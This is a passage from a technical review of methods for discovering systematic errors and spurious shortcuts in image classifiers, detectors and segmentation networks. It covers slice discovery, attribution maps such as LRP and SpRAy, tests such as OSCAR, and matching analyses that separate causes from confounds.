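If the phrase describes a real weakness, objects that match it better should fail more often. GH-ESD keeps the objects with a match score above 0.5, sorts them by score and slides a window along the list. It fits a straight line relating error to score in each window with at least five objects. It accepts the phrase if the steepest of these lines has a slope above 0.2, equivalent to the error rate rising by 10 points as the score goes from 0.5 to 1.

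Using the steepest line makes false alarms likely if the windows are small. Suppose five objects score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector fails on the last two. The slope is 30, although two failures among five objects prove very little. However, a stricter version of the test, which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and error and a *p*-value below 0.05, gave almost the same results. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78, against 0.77 for the steepest-line test.

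To test the method, the Apple researchers built a benchmark, GESD, from about 12,000 photographs, street scenes and pictures of faces. They pooled the errors of four detectors and one segmentation network. Three experienced researchers studied these errors and defined 21 failing subgroups for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. The detection results were:

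| Method | Precision at 5 | Precision at 10 | Precision at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

HiBug is the predecessor of HiBug2. FACTS was at a disadvantage because it works on whole images. GH-ESD outscored HiBug2 by more on false detections (0.64 to 0.51) than on missed objects (0.79 to 0.72). It also returned only 102 subgroups, compared with HiBug2's 3,666. A language model judged that 74% of GH-ESD's subgroups matched one that the experts had defined, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. On segmentation, GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.81, although it failed completely on surfboards lying on land.

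The trend test found no consistent rise in errors for the rejected proposal "very distant cars", although small objects are among the best-documented difficulties for detectors. The benchmark may explain this result. To get a clean test, it replaces every error outside the defined subgroups with the correct answer, and none of the 21 detection subgroups is defined by distance or size. Most missed detections of distant cars would therefore have been removed before the trend test.

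### Do the proposals go beyond what people already suspect?

A language model learns from what people have written, so it may propose only failures that people already expect. The best available test comes from *GH-ESD*, which scored its two sources of proposals separately. Proposals from the language model's general knowledge reached a precision at 10 of 0.62, while those drawn from image descriptions reached 0.21. Together they reached 0.73, and only 14% of the patterns overlapped. General knowledge therefore accounted for most of the precision, but the image descriptions added patterns that it had not supplied.

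The gain of 0.11 probably overstates the value of looking at the images. Precision at 10 does not penalise extra proposals, so a longer list can only help. A fairer comparison would give the language model the same number of additional guesses without the image descriptions. On the other hand, the benchmark favours general knowledge, because its subgroups are ones that three experts recognised and could name, such as closed umbrellas, open books and babies' faces. A strange failure that no expert recognised would not be in the benchmark, so finding it would not improve the score.

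Results on the older datasets are even weaker evidence of discovery. GH-ESD scored 1.0 on Waterbirds, but its instructions to the language model included the fact that the birds had been cut out and placed on different backgrounds. It also beat FACTS, by 0.69 to 0.62, on the photographs of six classes in six contexts, but those instructions named all six contexts. LADDER's instructions avoided such hints, but bird backgrounds and chest tubes are well-known examples of shortcuts, and GPT-4o's training data probably included discussions of both.

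An artificial test by Ghosh and colleagues is more convincing. In one class, every image had a yellow box to the left of a red box, while in the other, the boxes were placed at random. LADDER correctly found that the classifier relied on this arrangement. General knowledge gives no reason to suspect it, so the language model must have got the idea from the captions. The example is simple, and its captions recorded the positions of the boxes, but it shows that grounding can produce a proposal nobody would have made in advance.

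### Taking the candidates from the data

Another way to avoid familiar guesses is to have the language model extract words without asking it what might go wrong. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for models such as CLIP that rank images by how well they match a text. It captions every image in a collection and has a language model list the objects and descriptions in each caption. It then compares how often each item appears among the top-ranked images and in the whole collection.

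The captioning model makes mistakes, but these need not reverse the result. Suppose it mentions an item in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that do not. The observed difference in frequency is then, on average,

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

If smiles appear in 50% of the top images and 30% of all images, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, then 45% of the captions for the top images and 31% of all captions mention smiles. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14 but keeps its direction. The argument depends on α and β being the same among the top images as elsewhere. They could differ if, for example, the top images are unusually clear and the captioning model describes clear images more fully.

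Parent and colleagues used the model AIMv2 to rank a collection of faces by how closely they matched the word "person". Asian women's share of the top images was 19 percentage points higher than their share of the collection, and smiling people's share was 12 points higher. In a second collection, 14 of the 15 associations they could compare had the same direction, although one of the 14 shrank from 6 points to 0.4.

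The items also predicted which images would rank in the top 5%, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.93 at 16 items per query. This figure measures how closely the items track the ranking, not whether a model classifies the images correctly. SPELUNKA can therefore reveal an unsuspected link, but someone still has to find out whether the link causes errors.

Hospitals already have descriptions of many of their images. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) ran a version of Domino on chest X-rays together with their radiology reports and technical records. To explain a failing subgroup, they looked for words that were more prominent in its reports than in those of correctly classified patients from the same class. This comparison uses only word frequencies, without a language model.

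They planted three kinds of failure and repeated each experiment 100 times. The scores are precision at 10, except in the last row, which gives the share of all misclassified X-rays that belonged to the planted subgroup.

| Information used | Spurious correlation (medical devices) | Rare subgroup (side view) | Wrong labels (front view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and reports | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
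| Reports | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Technical records | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Images and technical records | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| No search, all errors | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Adding reports to the images helped only with the rare subgroup. The technical records did best there because they state the view direction, which was the answer. For wrong labels, searching the images was no better than taking all the errors.

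The words were more useful than one would expect from the scores. "Tube" and "line" pointed to medical devices, and "lateral" to the side view. For the front view, the most distinctive word was "portable", which makes sense only to a reader who knows that portable machines take X-rays from the front. Reports are also limited because radiologists write about the patient and may never mention a property of the image that misleads a classifier.

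### Wrong explanations for real errors

Driving data often lacks both labels and reports. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, searched for errors without either. They cut out every region that a segmentation network had classified as "person" or "bicycle" and ran a separate detector on each one. They counted a region as an error if the detector did not find the predicted object there. They then captioned these regions and kept those whose nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space showed the same thing.

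On BDD100K, two networks repeatedly labelled patches of snow and parts of cars as people. On ACDC, the researchers found only scattered errors with no recognisable pattern. Human evaluators agreed with 68% to 95% of the framework's decisions about which BDD100K errors formed a pattern. The detectors used in the first step were less reliable, correctly judging whether a region was an error in 65% to 75% of cases on BDD100K and 49% to 69% on ACDC. The framework examines only regions that the network labelled as a person or bicycle, so it cannot find pedestrians that the network missed entirely.

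A caption can also give the wrong reason for a real error. The captioning model described some reflections as being in water, but the evaluators saw that they were on car bonnets. VISLIX, an interactive tool by Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), had similar trouble. It clusters a detector's errors using both the object and its surroundings. A vision-language model then answers questions about each error, and a language model generates follow-up questions and an explanation.

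Six specialists in driver assistance tried VISLIX on detectors of cars, people, dogs and chairs. They found it useful overall, but two said its explanations could be superficial. In one cluster, the detector had trouble with very small chairs, but VISLIX attributed the errors to fabric, spheres and wigs. Yan and colleagues tried giving the language model the share of the image that each detection covered, but it often still treated tiny detections as large. VISLIX examines errors as cropped regions, which probably makes small size harder to notice.

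VISLIX also lets users test their own ideas, but the results need careful interpretation. One specialist searched for cars in snow and got a subgroup in which the detector had found only 27% of the cars. That subgroup contained eight missed cars, which implies only three correct detections. The search also covers only explanations of errors and adds nearby correct detections afterwards, so the resulting group will tend to show poor performance whether or not snow is the problem.

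### Generating the missing images

If the collection has no images that fit a proposal, Metzen and colleagues' PromptAttack can create them using a text-to-image generator. It writes descriptions that combine different properties and measures how often the classifier gets the resulting images wrong. To limit the number of descriptions, it uses combinatorial testing, which covers all small combinations without trying every large one. For example, four properties with three values each have 81 full combinations, but nine well-chosen descriptions cover every pair of values from different properties.

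The generator can add errors of its own. Rare combinations are probably rare in its training data too, so it may leave out a requested property or draw the object badly. If it omits the object from 20% of the images, even a perfect classifier will appear to fail on those images. People can catch this by checking whether each image matches its description.

A subtler problem is that the generator may add something nobody requested. If it tends to draw bicycles smaller whenever the description mentions snow, the classifier may fail because of the bicycles' size, but the failure would be attributed to snow. The images would still match their descriptions despite this confound. Metzen and colleagues call for more controllable and reliable image generation. Until that exists, a failure found on generated images needs to be confirmed on real photographs of the same combination, even if someone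 has to take new ones.

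## How can one see which cues a model relies on?

Finding a subgroup where a model fails doesn't reveal which cues the model used in those images. CB-SLICE identifies these cues by switching named concepts on and off, but most models have no such concepts. Other methods trace a decision back to parts of the image or to features inside the network. Unlike a search through errors, they can expose a shortcut while test accuracy is still high.

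### Attribution maps and the copyright tag

An attribution map gives each pixel a score for how much it contributed to the model's answer, and researchers usually display it as a heatmap. One way to compute it is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the model's output for a class, *f*(*x*), and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it. The scores of the *d* inputs add up to the original output:

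$$\sum_{p=1}^{d} R_p = f(x)$$

Grad-CAM, another common method, uses the coarse grid of a late layer to mark the image regions whose features raise the score for the class.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to find the copyright tag in horse pictures. They compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small image patches. Both had excellent test accuracy. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that these tags were specific to the horse pictures.

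The researchers then checked this by editing the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap because they changed only the tag.

### Sorting the maps with SpRAy

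A heatmap describes a single decision, and Delzer and Bender point out that looking at individual maps can't establish that a model consistently avoids a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps for a whole class into recurring patterns.

SpRAy computes a map for every image in the class, shrinks the maps, and links each one to those most similar to it. It then calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links. If the maps form four well-separated groups, four eigenvalues lie close to zero and the next is clearly larger, so the gap suggests how many groups to look for. SpRAy then clusters the maps, and a person looks at each group and decides what its maps highlight. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a two-dimensional plot in which groups are easier to spot. The groups can also serve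 as group labels for retraining.

In a simple test by Delzer and Bender, half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset were red. The maps fell into two groups, one for colour and one for shape. For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of riding, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because resizing pictures of different shapes to the same size puts it in different places. If so, SpRAy may miss a cue whose position varies from image to image.

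SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that had seemed to classify horses soundly. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

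### Objects that the model hardly needs

Singla and Feizi built the Salient ImageNet dataset by examining neurons instead of pixels. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, which makes its neurons easier to interpret. For each ImageNet class, people looked at the five neurons that contributed most to the class score and marked each one as core if it responded to something essential to the class, and as spurious otherwise. Most neurons were core, but for 15 classes all five were spurious.

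For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) had workers outline the objects in these 15 classes, which include skis, snorkels, hockey pucks and keyboard space bars. The outlines let them remove the object and check whether a model still gave the same answer. The table shows the accuracy of two networks whose last layer they retrained to choose among the 15 classes. DeiT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

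| Image shown to the network | DeiT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Object painted grey | 84.2% | 75.9% |
| Whole box around the object painted grey | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| Box filled with neighbouring background | 81.2% | 67.4% |

Random guessing among the 15 classes would be right about 7% of the time. Having so few classes makes it easier to succeed from context alone, but a DeiT choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes still gave the original label more than half the time. The surroundings are therefore often enough to produce the original label. This doesn't prove that a network ignores the object when it is present, so the researchers also added equal amounts of noise to the object and to the background. In many cases, noise in the background hurt performance more.

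The objects in these classes were much smaller and farther from the centre than those in RIVAL10, a comparison set of more typical ImageNet classes. Standard preprocessing makes this worse by cropping the image to a central square. The crop removed at most a quarter of any RIVAL10 object, but it cut some Hard ImageNet objects out entirely, leaving the network with only the context. Howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central, so size and position don't explain every case. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that dense foliage and the uniform colours of a baseball field are easy to learn.

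They also ranked the images in each class by how strongly the five spurious neurons responded. A standard ResNet-50 was significantly less accurate on the lowest-ranked images, such as skis without snow and snorkels without water. This links the cue to a subgroup on which the model does poorly, although skis photographed away from snow may also be unusual in other ways.

### Would anyone notice an unsuspected shortcut?

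Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) raised the chief objection to these methods in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a knee X-ray model that relies on a hospital's tag, and ask whether explanations of the model's decisions would reveal the problem if she knew nothing about the tag.

Researchers planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. In one dataset, the tag appeared on hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. The researchers then added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the answers switched to the planted class, they counted the model as relying on the cue. They counted a model as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

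They tested attribution maps, a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user has named, and a method that lists the most influential training images. When the user knew what to look for, the first two could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. To simulate a user who did not know, the researchers explained predictions only on images without the cue. None of the methods could then reliably distinguish a model with the shortcut from a normal one. This is hard to avoid with attribution maps, since an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight. The maps also suggested that normal models relied on a cue they did not use.

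The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Without a hint about possible shortcuts, no type of explanation helped participants detect the problem. With a hint, only the concept method helped, and only for visible cues.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. However, even if those explanations differ measurably, an engineer who has only one of the models might not notice anything wrong.

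The aeroplane padding shows that people can discover a shortcut they did not suspect. But the people who found it had invented the method, and the padding was visible in the images they examined. The objection is strongest when the cue is rare, invisible or absent from the images people examine.

### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, propose a test that needs no list of suspected cues. The vision transformer they use divides an image into 196 square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that the network processes together with the others. The test removes one token at a time and records how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls:

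$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Here *ŷ* is the confidence with all tokens, and *ŷ<sub>−k</sub>* is the confidence without token *k*. Painting over a patch can mislead a network because the painted patch is a new visual feature. A transformer can instead process the remaining tokens without filling the gap.

The researchers then compare the tokens inside the annotators' box around the object with those outside. Their maximum index divides the largest fall in confidence outside the box by the largest fall inside, and their average index does the same with the averages. A value above 1 means that the surroundings matter more. They applied both to ImageNet's validation images, leaving out those almost filled by the object. These are the average results for a network trained with ordinary labels:

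| Tokens covered by the object | Maximum index, easy images | Maximum index, hard images | Average index, easy images | Average index, hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 81–120 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

An image counts as easy if all three networks in the study classified it correctly, and as hard otherwise. Kang and colleagues conclude that errors are associated with greater reliance on the surroundings. For this network, the maximum index supports this only when the object covers at most 80 tokens. For larger objects, both indices are lower on the hard images.

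The maximum index also tends to be high for small objects because of how it is defined. An object covering 20 tokens leaves 176 outside, and the largest of those 176 values will usually exceed the largest of the 20 even if the model is not biased toward the background. On easy images, the average index is instead lowest for the smallest objects. These averages are therefore weaker evidence about small objects than the removal tests in Hard ImageNet. The two studies do agree on some classes. The space bar and the hockey puck were among the three classes with the highest maximum index on easy images for all three networks, and both are among Hard ImageNet's 15 classes.

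The test partly addresses the problem Adebayo and colleagues raised, because it can draw attention to a cue that nobody named. In some ImageNet pictures, the most influential tokens lay on a watermark. The test still requires a box around the object and a picture that contains the cue, and a badly drawn box can make a legitimate feature look spurious. It may also miss a cue that covers many patches, such as snow, because removing one patch leaves the others in place. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their indices against known spurious correlations.

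### Reading concepts from the weights

In September 2026, Chen, Li and Peng, in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, described a way to look for shortcuts in the network's learned connections. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of a vision transformer's internal computation. It has 6,144 features, of which only a few may be active at once, and this restriction encourages each feature to represent a single recognisable concept, such as "wheels". The strength of the connection from concept *s* to a later concept *t* is

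$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum is what concept *s* contributes to the layers between the two concepts, and the other term is the pattern that activates concept *t*. Their product is large when they match. Some strongly connected concepts are almost never active together, so the researchers multiply the connection strength by how often both are active. The resulting network is a concept circuit.

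To check whether these connections matter, they disabled the ten most important concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes by setting them to their average values. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% for CLIP and from 70% to 44% for a transformer trained on labels. When they disabled random concepts instead, accuracy was 66% for both models.

The search for shortcuts starts from the concept with the most influence on a class, then picks out other concepts that are strongly connected to it but rarely active alongside it in pictures of the class. It found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier research had reported both shortcuts, so the search seems to work for these two classes, though they are a small test.

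The criterion also excludes the most common kind of shortcut, because it counts a concept as "causal" if it has a strong connection and often appears with the class. Snow appears in most pictures of skis, so the method would probably classify it as a cause rather than a spurious cue. Chen and colleagues combine pictures from three datasets to reduce this problem, but that does not help if all three show skis on snow.

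They also used circuits to correct a classifier on Waterbirds. They disabled the concepts that appeared in the circuit for only one of the two backgrounds, which raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%. They needed to know which background each training image had, so the result doesn't show that the method can find an unknown cue. They also left out landbirds on water, so some of the gain could come from the classifier predicting "waterbird" more often in general.

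### A statistical test for a suspected cue

Some cues are invisible to people. For example, a network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although doctors generally can't point to the features that reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR to test for such cues without anyone having to recognise them in a heatmap.

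OSCAR compares three models. One is the model under test. A baseline model learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, is balanced across the labels, and the third model learns to predict the attribute itself. OSCAR divides every attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes the median rank of each region over all test images. It then removes from the ranks of the tested model and the attribute model whatever the baseline's ranks can predict, and correlates the remainders *e*:

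$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big(e_{\text{test}},\; e_{\text{attribute}}\big)$$

A high value means that the tested model relies on the same image regions as the attribute model, beyond what the task requires. To test whether this agreement could be due to chance, OSCAR shuffles the regions 10,000 times. This probably makes chance agreement look rarer than it is, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar scores, especially in a coarse Grad-CAM map, and shuffling breaks up that similarity.

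A more convincing check varied the strength of the shortcut. The researchers started with 10,000 CelebA training images, including only 25 of dark-haired women and 25 of blond men. The correlation for a ResNet-50 was 0.96. As they added more of these exceptions, the correlation fell and eventually became negative, while worst-group accuracy rose. On chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute, the correlation fell from about 0.9 towards zero.

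The same experiments show that a model can contain information about an attribute without relying on it. A simple classifier could recover gender from the internal features of the most biased CelebA model with an area under the ROC curve of 0.982, compared with 0.972 for the balanced model, even though the balanced model had a much higher worst-group accuracy. Checking only whether gender was recoverable would therefore have shown almost no difference between the two models.

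OSCAR addresses two of Adebayo and colleagues' concerns. The baseline model offers some protection against false alarms, and the test does not depend on a person seeing the cue. But someone must still name the attribute and collect enough labelled images to train the other two models. The method also works well only when the images are roughly aligned, as cropped faces and chest X-rays are.

### Reliance and failure are separate facts

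The horse classifier scored well in testing even though it relied on the tag, and a model can also fail on a rare or inherently hard subgroup without relying on any shortcut. An August 2026 follow-up to OSCAR lets researchers measure how closely reliance and failure coincide within a dataset.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares the same three models on each image instead of averaging over the dataset first. This gives every image a shortcut map, showing where the tested model agrees with the attribute model, and a task map, showing where it agrees with the baseline. The method then describes each image as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, called shortcut groups. The researchers measured each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to pick the riskiest 20% of the other half.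 A random choice would catch 20% of the errors. The table gives the share caught for vision transformers trained on data with deliberately strengthened correlations.

| Dataset (suspected attribute) | Strongest shortcut agreement | Shortcut groups | Weakest task agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (gender) | 36.5% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| CheXpert chest X-rays (sex) | 27.8% | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| Waterbirds | 29.8% | 48.1% | 46.2% |
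| Camelyon17 tissue samples (hospital) | 17.1% | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| ISIC2019 skin lesions (source of the image) | 20.7% | 40.2% | 44.2% |

Picking the images with the strongest signs of reliance found few errors, and on the last two datasets it was no better than chance. This is to be expected because the test sets were balanced, so the shortcut matched the right answer for half of the images. A model that used only the background on such a Waterbirds test set would be wrong on half of the images, even though it relied on the background for all of them.

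Selecting images whose maps agreed weakly with the baseline's found far more errors, but part of this result may be an artefact. Each map explains its own model's answer, so when the tested model is wrong and the baseline is right, the maps explain different answers and are likely to differ for that reason alone. A useful control would be to select images only by whether the two models' answers differ.

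To link a cue to a failure, a developer needs evidence that accuracy falls where the cue is missing or misleading and recovers when the cue loses its influence. Achara and colleagues tested for this recovery by covering an eighth of each image. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, covering the regions that mattered most for the task lowered accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 points for random regions. Covering the shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but the gap between the best and worst subgroups widened by 1.7 points. On Camelyon17, the gap widened by 9.7 points.

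Covering pixels may fail because it creates unnatural images or leaves much of the cue in place, so the researchers also weakened the network's internal features in the shortcut regions. When they used the maps from the shortcut groups, the gap narrowed by 5.2 points on Waterbirds for both types of network. On chest X-rays, it narrowed by 13.8 points for the transformer but widened by 1.0 point for the ResNet. The method made little difference on Camelyon17 and ISIC2019, where staining, colour and resolution can reveal the source of an image. These cues are present throughout the image, so weakening selected regions can't remove them, and the model may still have relied on them even though the correction failed.

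## How can a cause be told apart from something that accompanies it?

To blame a failure on a condition, a developer has to show that the failure depends on that condition when everything else stays the same. Ordinary driving data seldom allow this. *EviScope* (2026), which presents a long-range object detector, lists scores by weather that range from 28 to 41. But the rainy images come from a different mix of routes than the other images, and the detector scored 38.1 on highways and 22 to 25 in cities and terminals. The paper therefore treats its weather scores as a description of where the detector is strong, not as evidence of a cause.

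The simplest method is to group objects by the suspected confound and compare them within each group. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) applies this to a score for whether a pedestrian is partly hidden. The hidden pedestrians in its test data were farther away on average (16.9 metres against 13.2), so the score might only have been tracking distance. Among pedestrians at similar distances, the score still detected heavily hidden ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89 to 0.93, while distance alone was close to guessing, at 0.46 to 0.59.

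*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) applies the same check to night. It measures how differently a vehicle detector behaves under two conditions. Night differed from clear daytime by 1.77 to 2.36, while two samples of the same condition differed by at most 0.44. The difference between night and clear daytime held in every band of object size, so a different mix of sizes can't explain it. Daytime rain, snow and cloud differed from clear daytime by only 0.41 to 0.50, which is about the level of noise.

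Bands work for one or two attributes. With more, most combinations of bands will contain few objects or none.

### Pairing each object with its closest match

Matching avoids this problem by comparing individual objects. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, describe a version developed at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany. It starts from two subgroups, *X* and *Y*, and the ordinary gap between them:

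$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X} P(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in Y} P(y)$$

Here *P* is the model's performance on one object. For each object in the smaller subgroup, the method then finds the most similar object in the other one. If *X* is the smaller, the match for *x* is

$$m(x) = \arg\min_{y \in Y} \sqrt{\sum_k \big(a_k(x) - a_k(y)\big)^2}$$

where *a<sub>k</sub>* is the value of the *k*-th attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The sum leaves out the attribute under suspicion, which defines the two subgroups. The method discards pairs that are farther apart than a cut-off τ and averages the performance gap over the set *C* of remaining pairs:

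$$\Delta_{\text{matched}} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{(x,\,y) \in C} \big(P(x) - P(y)\big)$$

If the raw gap is large but the matched gap is close to zero, the suspected attribute probably isn't the cause. If the gap remains after matching, the attribute could still be the cause.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested this on 7,394 street scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained a segmentation network on the scenes and recorded its IoU for each of 24,424 pedestrians. CARLA builds its pedestrians from a fixed set of 3D figures, and the network did worse on some figures than on others. To find out whether something about those figures caused the low scores, they matched pedestrians on distance, the share of the body in view, the number of pixels, the area of the box around the person and its horizontal position, with a cut-off of 0.2.

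They first checked that these attributes are related to performance. When they paired pedestrians at random, the differences in IoU had a standard deviation of 0.35. Matching on a single attribute reduced this by up to 13%, and each further attribute reduced it by less. Most of the spread remained even after matching on all five, so conclusions have to rest on averages over many pairs.

They then compared the two weakest figures, numbers 9 and 23, with the four strongest. The table shows how far each weak figure's IoU fell below that of the strongest four.

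| Strong figure | Figure 9, raw gap | Figure 9, matched gap | Figure 23, raw gap | Figure 23, matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

The raw gaps made the two figures look equally weak. After matching, figure 9's gap to figure 26 shrank to almost zero and changed sign, while figure 23's gap grew from 0.203 to 0.240. Figure 23 had apparently appeared in slightly easier situations, which hid part of its weakness.

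Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that extra training images of figure 23 could help, but that extra images of figure 9 would be inefficient. They did not retrain the network to test this advice, but the training data fit it. Figure 23 appears half as often as figure 26, whereas figure 9 is already fairly common. Rarity can't fully explain the scores, though, because figure 8 is much rarer than figure 9 and scores far better.

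### The pedestrians left without a match

Matching also splits the larger subgroup into pedestrians who served as matches and those who didn't. When the researchers matched figure 9 to figure 26, the pedestrians of figure 26 who served as matches had an average IoU of 0.377, while the others averaged 0.616. All of these pedestrians are the same 3D figure, so the figure can't explain the difference. The matching also didn't use IoU to make the split, so a developer can compare the two groups attribute by attribute to see what makes the matched pedestrians hard.

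The search can also run in the other direction. Figure 8 has fewer pedestrians than figure 9, so the method looked for matches among figure 9's pedestrians. The matches averaged 0.509 and the rest averaged 0.391. Whatever makes figure 9 score badly should be common among the rest, but Gannamaneni and colleagues do not identify the attribute.

The same averages show how little the two groups overlap. Figure 9's average is about 0.40, so figure 26's is about 0.59. Figure 26's pedestrians average 0.377 if they served as matches and 0.616 if they didn't, so an overall average of 0.59 means that only about 12% of them did. For figure 4 the share is about 18%, although figures 4 and 9 appear about equally often. Either many of figure 9's pedestrians had no close match, or the method used the same few people repeatedly. The matched gaps are therefore based on far fewer people than the total of 24,424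 suggests, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

### What escapes the comparison

Matching can only equalise recorded attributes, and the list did not include lighting, pose or the background behind the person. If figure 23 had walked mostly in shaded streets, its gap would have remained after matching and been wrongly attributed to the figure instead of the shade. A simulator can guard against this by placing figures at random, but real recordings lack this protection. For example, matching night scenes from nuScenes to day scenes on size and distance would not account for location, even though most of the night scenes come from Singapore.

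Even a recorded attribute may be matched too loosely. The researchers kept boxes of up to 100,000 pixels and rescaled their areas linearly. If the largest box is near that limit, boxes of 200 and 2,000 pixels differ by only about 0.02 after rescaling, as much as a 2-metre difference in distance from the car. Yet that difference in size can determine whether a network recognises a person at all. Using the logarithm of the area would separate small pedestrians better.

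More seriously, the researchers kept only pedestrians with an IoU above zero, which excluded everyone the network missed entirely. Suppose the network misses 30% of people in dark clothes and 5% of people in light clothes, and reaches an IoU of 0.5 on everyone else. If misses count as zero, the average IoU is 0.35 for dark clothes and 0.475 for light clothes. Excluding the misses makes both averages 0.5, which removes the most dangerous effect of dark clothing from the data before matching begins.

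In *Occlusion for Free*, a detector missed 27% of the pedestrians who were largely hidden but only 3% of those in plain view, so an analysis of only the detected pedestrians leaves out the harder hidden ones. This made little difference to the result. The area under the ROC curve for heavy occlusion was 0.909 for the detected pedestrians and 0.888 for all 709 annotated pedestrians, scored using the annotators' boxes. Nobody has repeated the CARLA comparison with the missed pedestrians counted as zero, though it would be easy to do.

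### When matching removes a real effect

A mediator is a property through which a cause acts. If a detector misses children because they are small, then small size is the mediator between being a child and being missed. Matching on a mediator removes a real effect. In this invented example, a detector's success depends only on how large a person appears in the image:

| | Found if large | Found if small | Share who are small | All found |
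|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90% | 50% | 30% | 78% |
| Children | 90% | 50% | 80% | 58% |

The detector's detection rate is 20 percentage points lower for children than for adults. The gap falls to zero when each child is matched with an adult of the same size in the image. How to interpret this result depends on why the children look small.

The children may look small because they stood farther from the car, perhaps in playgrounds set back from the road. Size is then a confound in testing, and the detector would do equally well on children and adults at the same distance. If they look small because their bodies are small, size is a mediator, and the detector does put children at greater risk. The table is the same in both cases, so no calculation on it can distinguish them without knowledge of how the images arose.

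A better comparison matches children and adults on distance and lets their size in the image vary. Suppose that at equal distances 60% of the children and 40% of the adults appear small in the image. The detector then finds 66% of the children and 74% of the adults. Of the original 20-point gap, 12 points came from where the children stood and 8 from their body size.

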